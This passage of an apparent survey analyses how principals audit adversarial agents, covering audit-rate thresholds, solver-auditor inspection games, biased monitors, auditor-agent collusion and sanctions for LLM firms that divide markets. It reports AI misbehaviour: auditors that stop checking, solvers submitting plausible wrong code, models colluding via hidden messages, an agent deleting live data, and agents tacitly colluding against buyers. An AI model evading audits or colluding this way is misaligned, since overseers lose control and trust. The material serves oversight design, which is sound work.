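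Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this choice for a large population with several kinds of claim. One of their examples is a US benefit programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In the model, each agent has a true type, such as an asset bracket, and reports a type that may be false. The principal commits in advance to an audit probability for each possible report. The agents see these probabilities and settle on an equilibrium. If there are several, the paper assumes they choose the one that is worst for the principal, so the principal does at least as well as the results state. An audit always exposes a lie, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment the liar received.

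In the paper's simplest example, half the agents have a low type and half have a high type. The principal pays 1 to an agent that claims a low type and 2 to one that claims a high type. The penalty is 3 for a false low claim and 4 for a false high claim, and each audit costs 1. An honest agent is worth 3 to the principal if its type is low and 4 if it is high, and a lying agent is worth nothing.

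No agent gains by falsely claiming to be low, so the principal audits only high claims, with probability *p*. A low agent gets 1 if it is honest and 2 − 4p on average if it lies, so lying pays when *p* is below 25%. The principal's average payoff per agent if everyone is honest is

½(3 − 1) + ½(4 − 2 − p) = 2 − p/2

If the low agents all lie, the principal also collects penalties from those it audits, and its payoff is

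½(0 − 2 + 4p − p) + ½(4 − 2 − p) = p

| Audit rate for high claims | Low agents in the worst equilibrium | Principal's payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Lie | 0 |
| 20% | Lie | 0.20 |
| 25% | Lie | 0.25 |
| 26% | Tell the truth | 1.87 |
| 30% | Tell the truth | 1.85 |
| 50% | Tell the truth | 1.75 |

At an audit rate of exactly 25%, low agents are indifferent between lying and honesty, and in the worst case they all lie. Just above 25%, they are all honest and the principal gets almost 1.875. The principal therefore has no best rate, because it can always gain a little by lowering the rate toward 25%, but in the worst case it loses most of its payoff at 25% itself.

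A small safety margin above the threshold is worth its cost. Auditing 30% of high claims costs the principal only 0.025 more than the unattainable ideal, and still deters lying if auditors miss one lie in seven. Each extra percentage point of auditing costs 0.005, while falling below the threshold costs about 1.6, so another point is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of mass lying by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

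### Finding the best audit policy

When agents can make several kinds of claim, auditing one kind more often can shift the lies to another. Suppose low, middle and top claims pay 1, 2 and 3, and a false claim caught by an audit brings a penalty of 4. If the principal audits 20% of middle claims and 40% of top claims, a false middle claim is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 on average and a false top claim 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. Low agents, who would get 1 by being honest, claim to be top. Middle agents get 2 by being honest, so they tell the truth. If the principal raises the audit rate for top claims to 46%, a false top claim is worth 1.16, and the low agents claim to be middle instead. To keep everyone honest, the principal has to audit more than 25% of middle claims and more than 50% of top claims.

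The same threshold structure holds for any number of types. The principal works out the value of the most profitable lie. Agents who would be paid more than this for telling the truth do so, and those who would be paid less all tell that lie.

Das and colleagues use this structure to find the best policy. They choose the lowest type that will be honest and the false claim that every type below it will make. The principal does not audit claims below the honest threshold. It audits the chosen claim just enough to set the value of lying, and audits each remaining claim slightly more than it would take to match that value. That leaves only the value of lying to choose, and it must be between the payments of the highest type that lies and the lowest type that is honest. The principal's payoff changes linearly with this value, so the best choice is very close to one of the two limits. Das and colleagues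 call the resulting policies "critical audit vectors".

With *m* types, there are about *m*² critical vectors. Calculating each one's payoff from scratch would take about *m*⁴ steps in total, but storing running totals reduces this to about *m*². For 200 types, that is roughly 40,000 steps instead of 1.6 billion. Trying every combination of whole-number percentages would take more than 10²⁰ trials for ten types. The algorithm gets as close to the best possible payoff as the principal wants.

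Sometimes the best policy is to let some agents lie about their type. In one simulation with three types, when most agents had the top type, letting everyone claim to be top cost less than running enough audits to keep the others honest. A principal that cares about society as a whole tolerates more lying than one that cares about its own payoff, because payments and penalties only transfer money between parties.

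The principal may not know how many agents there are of each type, and the proportions may change. The critical vectors do not depend on these proportions, so the principal can try them in successive rounds and favour those that have worked well. Over *T* rounds, its total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight grows no faster than about the square root of *T*, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per round. The algorithm halves its safety margin in every round. This works in the model because the principal knows the payments and penalties exactly and agents respond to them perfectly, but a real principal should stop shrinking the margin well before it disappears.

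### Fixed budgets and audits that respond to reports

A principal may have a fixed number of audits instead of a price for each. Suppose it has 20 audits for 100 agents in the two-type example and uses them all on high claims. If everyone is honest, there are 50 high claims and the audit rate is 40%, so a low agent would do worse by lying. But if more than 30 of the 50 low agents lie, there are more than 80 high claims, the rate falls below 25%, and every low agent does better by lying. Honesty and mass lying are therefore both equilibria, and a principal that plans for the worst has to expect mass lying.

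Das and colleagues calculate that, to rule this out, the number of audits must exceed the number of agents multiplied by the gap between the two highest payments, divided by the highest penalty. In the example, this is 100 × (2 − 1)/4 = 25, so 26 audits are enough. The principal will normally use only about half of them, because auditing 25% of 50 honest high claims takes 12 or 13. The rest are kept in reserve so that the low agents would not benefit from lying together.

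To use such a reserve, the principal has to adjust its audits to the pattern of reports. When it can buy as many audits as it likes, adjusting adds almost nothing to what a fixed policy can achieve, provided that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. Its only benefit is to remove the need for a safety margin. In the example, the principal could audit exactly 25% of high claims when exactly half the agents claim to be high, and audit everyone otherwise. Mass lying would change the pattern and trigger a full audit, so the principal would get 1.875.

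This rule would work badly in a small group. If each of ten agents is equally likely to be either type, honest reports would split evenly in only about 25% of rounds, and the principal would audit everyone in the rest. A fixed audit rate with a margin is safer. Das and colleagues assume a very large population and leave finite groups and imperfect audits to future work.

### What carries over to AI agents

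Das and colleagues wrote their model for benefit claims, loan applications and similar cases, and their simulations do not involve AI systems, but some of the model applies directly to AI agents. An agent may claim that a task is hard and needs a larger budget, or that its code has passed every test. A principal can set a separate audit rate for each kind of claim, audit more often the kinds that bring the agent more, and keep a margin above the threshold. The margin matters even more with AI agents, because some language models in Malenfant's experiments did not follow their payoffs closely.

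Automated audits of AI agents can also be cheap. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) puts the cost of checking one action of a workplace agent at $0.0028, with a typical delay of 0.43 seconds. It suggests checking actions with outside effects before they happen and checking only a sample of the rest. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares an auditor that examines every action in a run with one that examines only those that a filter flags. The full audit detected 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. The selective audit detected 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%, using about 69% less text.

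By the formula for mistaken audits, the full audit preserves 70% of the expected penalty's deterrent effect and the selective audit preserves 67%. The selective audit is therefore the better choice, since the principal could apply it to about three times as many runs for the same cost. But a flag from either audit should not lead straight to a sanction. If 100 of 10,000 runs are unsafe, the selective auditor would flag about 73 of the unsafe runs and about 584 safe ones.

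#### Copies that fail together

A sample of benefit claims is informative because claimants mostly make their decisions separately, but agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake on the same input. Suppose 100 agents each fail on 2% of days, and the principal audits five of them a day for ten days. If the failures are independent, the principal has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If all the agents fail on the same days, the chance is only 18%, because the four extra audits each day add no information. Spreading the same 50 audits over 50 days, one a day, would bring the chance back to 64%. When agents share a model, a principal should therefore spread its audits over different situations more than over different agents.

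Adding agents does not remove the shared risk either. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, write the variance of the average error of *N* agents as

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one agent's error and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not. In a test of seven language models on trading decisions, the second term was about half the variance of a single model. More capable models were more strongly correlated. In simulated markets, the agents kept prices closer to an asset's true value than random traders did, until they all read the same false commentary. Their pricing errors then rose to between five and seven times those of the random traders.

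*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates how much capital a firm would need to hold against its agents' failures. The firm would need $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent if all 256 share a base model. Similarly, in a marketplace that relies on deposits, an owner whose copies all break a rule on the same day may owe far more than the deposit. Copies that all make the same false claim can also use up a fixed audit budget, as in the example with 20 audits.

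A principal has to measure how often its agents fail together, because buying models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is. In one test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated link.

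#### Agents that can be replayed

A principal can often run an AI agent through the same situation many times, which an inspector cannot do with a benefit claimant. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a method for doing this with reported incidents. In one incident, an agent on the programming platform Replit had to fix a bug in a demonstration program while changes to the code were frozen. The test suite shared a database with the live system, so running the tests deleted live data. The method is to run a model repeatedly with and without the hazard, then estimate the hazard's effect from the difference in the rates of harm. A vendor can repeat this comparison on each new model before releasing it.

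Replay can also show which step caused a failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a run to a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue. It compares the results with runs in which the agent repeats its original action at that step, because some runs would succeed on a second attempt anyway. If the new action leads to success much more often, the original one probably caused the failure.

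With these methods, an audit can estimate how an agent tends to behave instead of checking a single claim. They also let a principal test rare situations without waiting for them to occur. But both need an environment that a program can restore to an earlier state. A marketplace cannot rerun a day of trading with the same customers, and a simulated version may leave out whatever caused the harm.

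#### Harm that belongs to no single report

In Das and colleagues' model, every loss from misreporting comes from a particular false report. But a group of AI agents can cause harm even when every report is true. The two agents that each spent $600 from a shared $1,000 budget could both report their purchases honestly, and an audit of either report would find nothing wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the reasoning behind a group's decision is spread over many agents and handovers, so no single log contains all of it. The principal therefore has to audit totals and sequences of actions as well as individual claims. In an example from *LatentRiskBench*, an agent sends a draft promotional email to an outside marketing platform. The action looks routine until the auditor traces the draft back and finds that it contains internal pricing.

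*BRA-Audit* (2026) proposes prioritising audits of steps in a group's work that affect many later ones, and of agents that nobody has checked for a long time. Each audit covers the chosen step and the earlier work it depends on, back to the last step that passed an audit. For suspected collusion, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests replaying an episode with some of the agents' communication removed to see whether they still coordinate. The paper recommends closer monitoring after a weak warning, limits on communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when the evidence is strong.

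## AI auditors and their incentives

A principal that cannot audit its agents' work can have another agent audit it, but the principal then loses direct control of the audit rate. Das and colleagues' principal could announce that it would audit 26% of high claims and then do so. An AI auditor checks only as much as its training and rewards lead it to check. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, for example, reviewers often approved code without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

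### A game between a solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a solver, which does a task, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the result. The solver's work is either aligned, meaning it does what the principal wants, or misaligned, such as a persuasive but wrong answer. The auditor has to decide without knowing which it is.

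| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Solver's reward if an audit finds its work aligned, or if there is no audit | 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward if an audit finds its work misaligned | −1 |
| Ω | Solver's extra benefit from misaligned work, with or without an audit | 0.5 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching misaligned work | 1 |
| r_audit | Auditor's cost for any audit | 0.2 |
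| r_fp | Auditor's additional cost if the work turns out to be aligned (a false positive) | 0.6 |

The benefit Ω represents a side effect of ordinary training. For instance, training on human approval can favour making a plausible guess over admitting ignorance.

Let p_align be the probability that the work is aligned and p_audit the probability of an audit. The solver's average payoff is

r_A − (1 − p_align) × [p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω]

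and the auditor's is

p_audit × [(1 − p_align)r_catch − p_align r_fp − r_audit]

In the example, aligned work always earns the solver 1. Misaligned work earns it 1.5 if there is no audit and −0.5 if there is one, so the solver does better with aligned work only if the audit rate is above 25%. The auditor gains 0.8 by auditing misaligned work and loses 0.8 by auditing aligned work, so the auditor benefits from auditing only if more than half the work is misaligned.

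Neither agent can settle on doing the same thing every time. If the solver's work is always aligned, the auditor does better to stop auditing. The solver then gains 0.5 by misbehaving, which makes it worthwhile for the auditor to check everything, which in turn makes aligned work the better choice again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each agent acts at random with a probability that leaves the other indifferent:

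p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp) = 0.8/1.6 = 50%

p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M) = 0.5/2 = 25%

These formulas hold if 0 < Ω < r_A − r_M and a catch earns the auditor more than an audit costs.

### Why a harsher penalty may not help

Suppose the principal lowers r_M from −1 to −3. An audit rate of 12.5% is now enough to make the solver indifferent, so the auditor audits half as often as before. But the share of aligned work stays at 50%, because r_M does not appear in the formula for p_align. The auditor's rewards have not changed, so it still breaks even only when half the work is misaligned. The harsher penalty makes the solver behave better at first, but the auditor then finds fewer problems and cuts back until misaligned work earns the solver as much reward as aligned work again. The share of work that is misaligned and unaudited rises from 37.5% to about 44%.

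To improve the solver's behaviour in this game, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for a catch from 1 to 9 increases the share of aligned work to 8.8/9.6, or about 92%, without changing the audit rate. This remedy has a limit when the verdicts are unreliable. Suppose the judge that settles each audit wrongly condemns one in ten pieces of aligned work, and the auditor gets its reward whenever the judge condemns something. If the catch reward is above 7.4, the auditor gains from auditing even if the solver never misbehaves. Agarwal and colleagues show that the auditor then checks everything and the solver always aims for aligned work, provided the penalty is large enough. The principal gets the behaviour it wants but has to pay for an audit every time.

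Economists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. The theory began with arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental protection. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) uses the example of drivers and police. A higher fine for speeding makes drivers slow down, so the police patrol less, and drivers speed up again until speeding is as common as before. Making lawful behaviour more rewarding has the same result. Tsebelis objected that Becker and others treated the chance of meeting a police officer like the chance of rain, which does not depend on what anyone decides.

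Becker's condition for deterrence still holds if the principal can fix the audit rate. In the example, if the auditor had to check 26% of the work, aligned work would always be the solver's best choice. But each audit would then lower the auditor's payoff by 0.8, so the auditor would stop checking if it could. Avenhaus and colleagues use the term "leadership" for an inspector's ability to announce a strategy and commit to it. A principal that delegates auditing has to find another way to make the commitment credible.

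People do not follow the theory exactly. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money. In each round, two players could steal from each other, and two inspectors could each pay 5 points to check one of them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and catching a thief earned the inspector 10. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, the higher fine should cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. In the experiment, both fell, and the higher fine deterred theft partly because inspections fell by less than predicted.

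An auditor might also respond more slowly or less completely during training than the formula implies, so Agarwal and colleagues judge a set of rewards by the behaviour the agents actually learn.

### Rewards that keep changing

The best outcome for the principal is that the work is always aligned and nobody has to audit it. That is not an equilibrium, because the solver would start to misbehave once training had adapted it to the lack of audits. Agarwal and colleagues use the delay before this happens, adding an outer loop that changes the rewards from time to time. They aim to keep the agents close to the outcome the principal wants, even though the agents would not stay there under fixed rewards.

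The outer loop chooses among eight sets of rewards, called profiles. One profile rewards the solver more for declining a task, another rewards the auditor more for catches, and another punishes both agents more for errors that the auditor misses. In each round, the program trains the solver and then the auditor under one profile, tests the pair on separate problems, and scores the results by the principal's own values. It then picks the next profile with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose results are uncertain. The algorithm favours profiles that have scored well recently but still tries those it has used little.

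They tested the method on programming problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor writes a single test that the program should fail if it has a bug, or declines to object. Reference tests then determine whether the program is correct.

| Result | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
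| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Correct program, auditor wrongly flags it | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

The three baselines each had the same number of training steps. One trained a solver without an auditor. The "fixed binary" baseline trained both agents with rewards that were always 0 or 1, and the "fixed default" baseline used one of the eight profiles throughout.

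Agarwal and colleagues count any wrong program the solver submits as a hallucination. On 200 problems kept out of training, the changing rewards cut the hallucination rate from 61.9% to 28.6%. That was 52% lower than the best of the baselines, which ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks, the rate was 56.8% with the changing rewards and 84.0% with the fixed binary rewards, a reduction of 32%.

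Much of the improvement came from declining hard problems. A solver can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining. When the experimenters trained a solver alone and rewarded it 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the held-out problems and hallucinated on 1%. The solver trained with changing rewards was more selective about which problems it declined. When the experimenters forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the held-out problems it would otherwise have declined, compared with 58% of all the problems.

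On LiveCodeBench, however, the pair trained with changing rewards was worth less to the principal than the original model or the pair trained with fixed binary rewards, because its solver declined too often. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the balance the solver had learned between answering and declining did not suit the new problems. The values assigned to each outcome may also have contributed. The principal gets 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches but only 0.1 when the solver declines, so a wrong program is better for the principal than no program if the auditor catches more than 73% of wrong programs. The solver would have failed on 99% of the LiveCodeBench problems it declined, and a principal that had to pay for each wrong program might well have preferred that it decline them.

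The fixed default run gives the clearest example of an auditor that stops auditing. Partway through training, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver improving and leaving too few errors to catch. That cannot be the whole explanation, since about 60% of the solver's answers to the held-out problems were still wrong at the end. The rewards may also have contributed. The auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and nothing for failing to object to a wrong program, so an auditor that was bad at writing tests did best to write none. Once the auditor stopped objecting, the solver earned 0.1 for a wrong program, the same as for declining, so it had no reason to decline.

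The experiment is better evidence for varying the rewards than for the algorithm that chose them. Over 80 rounds, the algorithm used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, and a simple rotation would have used each one 10 times. The experiment had no rotation among its baselines. Under two of the profiles, the solver also lost reward for wrong programs that the auditor had missed. This penalty was possible only because the reference tests exposed those programs, and a principal with such tests has less need of an auditor. Each method had only one main training run.

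The frequency of the changes also mattered. With roughly the same total training, 40 long rounds worked better than 80 shorter ones, and 160 very short ones worked worst. The agents need time to adapt to a profile before its score is informative. The method therefore suits a developer that can keep retraining both agents, but not a marketplace that hosts agents trained by others.

### Checking what the auditor let through

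A principal that sees only how many breaches an auditor catches cannot tell how thoroughly the auditor is checking. An auditor that reports five faulty jobs out of 100 may have checked half the jobs when 10% were faulty, or a tenth of them when 50% were. If the principal rewards the auditor for the number it catches, the auditor earns the same in both cases, but checking a tenth of the jobs takes less work. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* finds that when several levels of monitoring produce the same number of catches, the principal can induce only the lowest. Raising the penalty for breaches can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the principal can induce. If the auditor itself strongly wants to prevent breaches, the principal can instead induce only high levels of monitoring.

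Agarwal and colleagues propose that the principal have a judge review everything the auditor flags and a fixed share ρ of the work it passes, chosen at random. The judge could be a person or a more reliable AI procedure. The program draws the sample after the solver and the auditor have acted, so neither can know in advance which passed work the judge will review. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both can lose reward.

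This gives the principal back its control over the lowest possible rate of review. If the judge never errs, random review alone deters the solver when

ρ(r_A − r_M) > Ω

even if the auditor never flags anything. In the example, the principal has to review more than 25% of the work when r_M is −1 and more than 12.5% when it is −3. A harsher penalty now saves money without any loss of deterrence, because no auditor can respond by cutting ρ. If the judge sometimes errs, random review alone has to be more frequent or the penalty larger. Deterrence can then fail whatever the penalty if the auditor flags correct work more often than wrong work, because the judge will wrongly condemn some of it.

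The principal must also account for the sampling when it estimates the error rate. Suppose the auditor flags 100 answers out of 1,000, and the judge finds 80 of them wrong. The judge also reviews 5% of the other 900, which is 45 answers, and finds two wrong. Each of these two represents 20 wrong answers, so the estimate is 80 + 40 = 120 wrong answers, or 12%. Dividing the 82 wrong answers found by the 145 reviewed would give an error rate of 57%.

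A related method from economics deliberately arranges a few breaches to see whether the monitor reports them. This also gives the auditor something to find when the solver is behaving well. With a catch reward of 9 and the other numbers as before, the auditor breaks even when one piece of work in 12 is misaligned. If the principal planted faults in slightly more than one piece in 12, the auditor would gain from auditing even if the solver never misbehaved. The auditor must not be able to tell planted faults from real ones, and the principal has to remove the planted ones before anyone uses the work.

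### How much power to give a biased monitor

An auditor weaker than the agent it oversees may be unable to judge the agent's work but still able to detect the agent's aims, perhaps by reading its reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues study how much such a monitor should be allowed to do. They return to the model in which an agent sees the right action, a number from 0 to 1, but prefers an action that is higher by the agent's bias, *b*. The monitor cannot see the right action, but it knows *b* and has its own bias, *w*. The human's loss is again the squared error.

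The human can give the monitor one of three powers.

Under approval, the monitor either lets the agent act freely or blocks it, which fixes the action at ½. The monitor approves if (b − w)² is at most 1/12 + w².

Under delegation, the monitor chooses which actions to permit. It sets a cap of 1 + 2w − b if the agent wants higher actions than the monitor does, and a floor of 2w − b if the agent wants lower ones. If their biases differ by ½ or more, the monitor permits only the action ½ + w.

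Under reward design, the monitor chooses the agent's rewards. It subtracts 2(*b* − *w*) from the agent's reward for each unit of the action, and the agent then chooses the right action plus *w*. The monitor's bias, *w*, has replaced the agent's bias, *b*, and the human's loss is *w*².

Bergemann and colleagues say that approval resembles existing schemes in which a trusted model decides whether to use an untrusted model's output, and that delegation resembles software that restricts an agent's tools. Reward design resembles training in which one model's criticism helps set another's reward.

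Giving the monitor more power never hurts the monitor, but it may hurt the human. The table gives the human's average loss when the monitor has a bias of 0.1.

| Monitor's power | Agent has no bias | Agent has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or block | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the agent has no bias, a biased monitor that can only approve or block does no harm, because it prefers the agent's action to the fixed alternative. A monitor that can set limits imposes a minimum of 0.2 to push the action up, and one that can set rewards passes its whole bias on to the agent. If the agent has a bias of 0.3, giving the monitor these extra powers is worthwhile, because it corrects most of that bias.

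The best choice therefore depends on how likely the agent is to be biased. With these two possible biases, approval is best by Bergemann and colleagues' formulas if the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, delegation if it is between 9% and 12%, and reward design if it is higher. The monitor's bias also matters. If the chance of a biased agent is 5%, the human should let the monitor design rewards only if its bias is below about 0.06, and should limit it to approval if its bias is above about 0.08.

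#### A menu that gets the right action

The human can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each possible report of the agent's bias. Each schedule cancels exactly the reported bias. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 has an incentive to report an agent's bias of 0.3 as 0.2, because the agent would then exceed the right action by 0.1, which matches the monitor's own bias.

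To prevent this, every schedule also permits two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0. Their rewards are set so that the agent takes one only when the schedule does not cancel its bias and the right action is close to 1 or 0. Suppose the high extreme is 1.6. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the agent takes exactly the action the monitor wants 90% of the time, but takes 1.6 the other 10%. The monitor's average loss is then about 0.030, compared with 0.010 for an honest report. The monitor therefore does best by reporting honestly, and the agent then takes the right action every time.

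The human does not need to know the monitor's bias for this to work, only an upper limit on its size. If the limit is W, the high extreme must be greater than

1 + W + √(W² + 2W)

which is about 1.56 when W is 0.1. The low extreme must be equally far below 0. The result also requires that the monitor know the agent's bias exactly, that the agent see the right action, that both respond to their incentives as the model assumes, and that the human set the menu in advance. The rewards themselves must cost the human nothing.

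Knowing the bias exactly is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose an honest monitor's estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The agent then takes an extreme action 5% of the time, and the human's average loss is about 0.022. If the monitor could choose rewards freely and made the same errors, the average loss would be only 0.0125. A device meant to correct a biased monitor can therefore make an inaccurate one more harmful. In a real system, the extreme action might also be something no principal could safely permit, even if the agent is never meant to take it.

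### Collusion between auditor and agent

The monitor in this model has its own aims but makes no deal with the agent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985, a working paper that became an article in 1986) examines what happens when a supervisor can make a deal with the agent below it. In the paper's example, a worker makes parts, some of which are faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports to the principal, who cannot observe quality directly.

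If the worker and the engineer can't make side deals, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the engineer's report. This model takes the engineer's effort as given, whereas the paid supervisor in Ray's model needs an incentive to monitor at all. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer for hiding faults, the two can share whatever the worker gains from a good report. In the simplest case, this makes the reports worthless, and the principal is better off not hiring an engineer.

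Tirole identifies two situations in which a supervisor is still useful. If the principal eventually sees some result related to quality, the principal can make the supervisor's pay depend on that result. And if the supervisor is indifferent to risk and the results can be measured fully in money, the supervisor can guarantee the principal a fixed income and keep the rest. The supervisor then bears the whole cost of any fault it hides.

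*Supervision, Collusion and Delegation*, a lecture from the University of Oslo, uses a version of the model to show what it costs to prevent collusion. Suppose a task is worth 4 to the principal and costs the agent either 0 (easy) or 1 (hard), with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Without a supervisor, the principal pays the agent 1 every time and keeps 3. A supervisor that charges 0.1 can prove that the task was easy in 80% of easy cases, and the principal then pays the agent nothing. If the supervisor is honest, the principal keeps 3.3 on average after the supervisor's fee.

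The agent would pay up to 1 to have the proof hidden. Secret favours are an inefficient form of payment, so suppose the supervisor gets only half their value. *Supervision, Collusion and Delegation* shows that the principal must then pay the supervisor at least 0.5 for each proof. These rewards average 0.2 per task, which is more than the supervisor's fixed charge of 0.1, so they replace it.

| Arrangement | Principal keeps |
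|---|---|
| No supervisor | 3.0 |
| Honest supervisor | 3.3 |
| Supervisor takes bribes | 2.9 |
| Reward of 0.5 for each proof, no fixed charge | 3.2 |

Preventing collusion would cost nothing extra if the supervisor could pay 0.1 in advance for the chance to earn these rewards. A developer can easily outbid a bribe with training rewards, which cost it no money, but outbidding may be expensive for a marketplace that pays its auditors in money. To outbid a bribe, the principal also has to know what the agent can offer. If the auditor and the agent have the same goal, the auditor may hide evidence without being bribed.

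The form of the evidence also matters. In the lecture's example, the supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) found that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra when a supervisor monitors effort and reports this kind of "hard" information. A principal should therefore ask an AI auditor for evidence that others can check, such as a test that the program fails, instead of an opinion on whether the program is sound.

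Tirole thought that most hidden rewards in organisations are favours rather than money, and that long relationships help people enforce these exchanges. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies found that foremen in the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. In Tirole's view, this helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Language models can also collude through hidden messages, as Agarwal and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. A principal could assign auditors to agents at random and change the pairs often, but this would help little if all the auditors were copies of the same model and treated one another's favours as their own.

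An agent can also pay a supervisor not to look, so that there is no evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information, because a supervisor paid for what it finds then has enough reason to look. When monitoring is expensive or rarely produces information, the principal also needs to arrange random reviews by a judge that has no dealings with the supervisor or the agent.

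## Published rules and sanctions for interacting agents

The operator of a marketplace can publish rules for everyone who trades there, monitor the trades and penalise anyone who breaks the rules, even though it cannot retrain the agents. These powers are most needed when agents cause harm together, and the best-studied case is collusion between competing firms.

### How two firms divide a market

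Collusion means that agents coordinate for their own gain against the principal or the public, with or without an explicit agreement. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied it in a market with two firms and two products, A and B. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make. The more of a product the firms make in total, the lower its price:

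price = 100 − (total quantity)/2

Economists call this Cournot competition. In the main version, firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs.

Suppose the firms compete for a single round. In equilibrium, each makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. Now suppose that firm 1 makes only A and firm 2 makes only B. Each then earns the most, 1,800, by making 60 units and selling them at 70. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, falls by a third.

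Firm 1 could earn an extra 200 in one round by also making 20 units of B, but firm 2 would lose 600. If firm 2 retaliated, both could end up back at 1,444. A firm that expects many more rounds therefore has reason not to make its rival's product, even if the two never exchange a message. An inspector who looked only at firm 1 would see a business that concentrates on the product it makes most cheaply.

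Language models can reach this arrangement without instructions to collude. Lin and colleagues had the same model run both firms and told each agent to maximise its long-run profit. The agents saw the results of the last 15 rounds and kept notes on their plans, but could not communicate and did not know that the market would close after 50 rounds. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and consumer surplus fell to about 73% of its competitive level. Once a firm stopped selling a product, it never resumed. The firms still divided the market when Lin and colleagues narrowed the cost difference to 49 versus 50. Many of the six models they tested divided the market, but only a few cut output enough to harm buyers.

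### A public ladder of sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent market division with a "governance graph". This is a public file, fixed before trading starts, that lists the standings a firm can have and the events that move it between them.

| Standing | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | A public notice | Expires after a set time |
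| Fined | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Sustained recovery, or a credit for good conduct |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A program called the Oracle looks for four signs of coordination in the public record: firms that change output in the same direction at once, firms whose quantities stay unusually close together, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that specialises in one product. It uses no language model and opens a case when the figures cross fixed thresholds. A second program, the Controller, then changes the firm's standing. The Controller can make only the changes listed in the public file. It records each change and the evidence for it in a log whose existing entries cannot be altered. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rules, so an outsider can check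 which version applied.

A firm earns a credit after two rounds of recovery and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while the market is too concentrated. With two firms, that means one sells more than about 77% of a product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues included these forms of relief to give a firm caught colluding a reason to stop instead of hiding the collusion better.

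The fines satisfy Becker's deterrence condition if they are imposed often enough. In the example above, a firm in a divided market would keep 1,170 of its 1,800 after a 35% fine, less than it could earn by competing. Dividing the market becomes less profitable than competing if the firm is fined 35% in more than about 56% of rounds, or 100% in more than about 20%.

### Testing the ladder against a written ban

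Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times without rules, 90 times with a written ban in the firms' instructions, and 90 times with the governance graph. The ban prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, and included a warning that decisions "may be monitored", but no firm was penalized under it. Under the governance graph, each firm received a notice every round with its own standing, its rival's standing and advice on how to recover.

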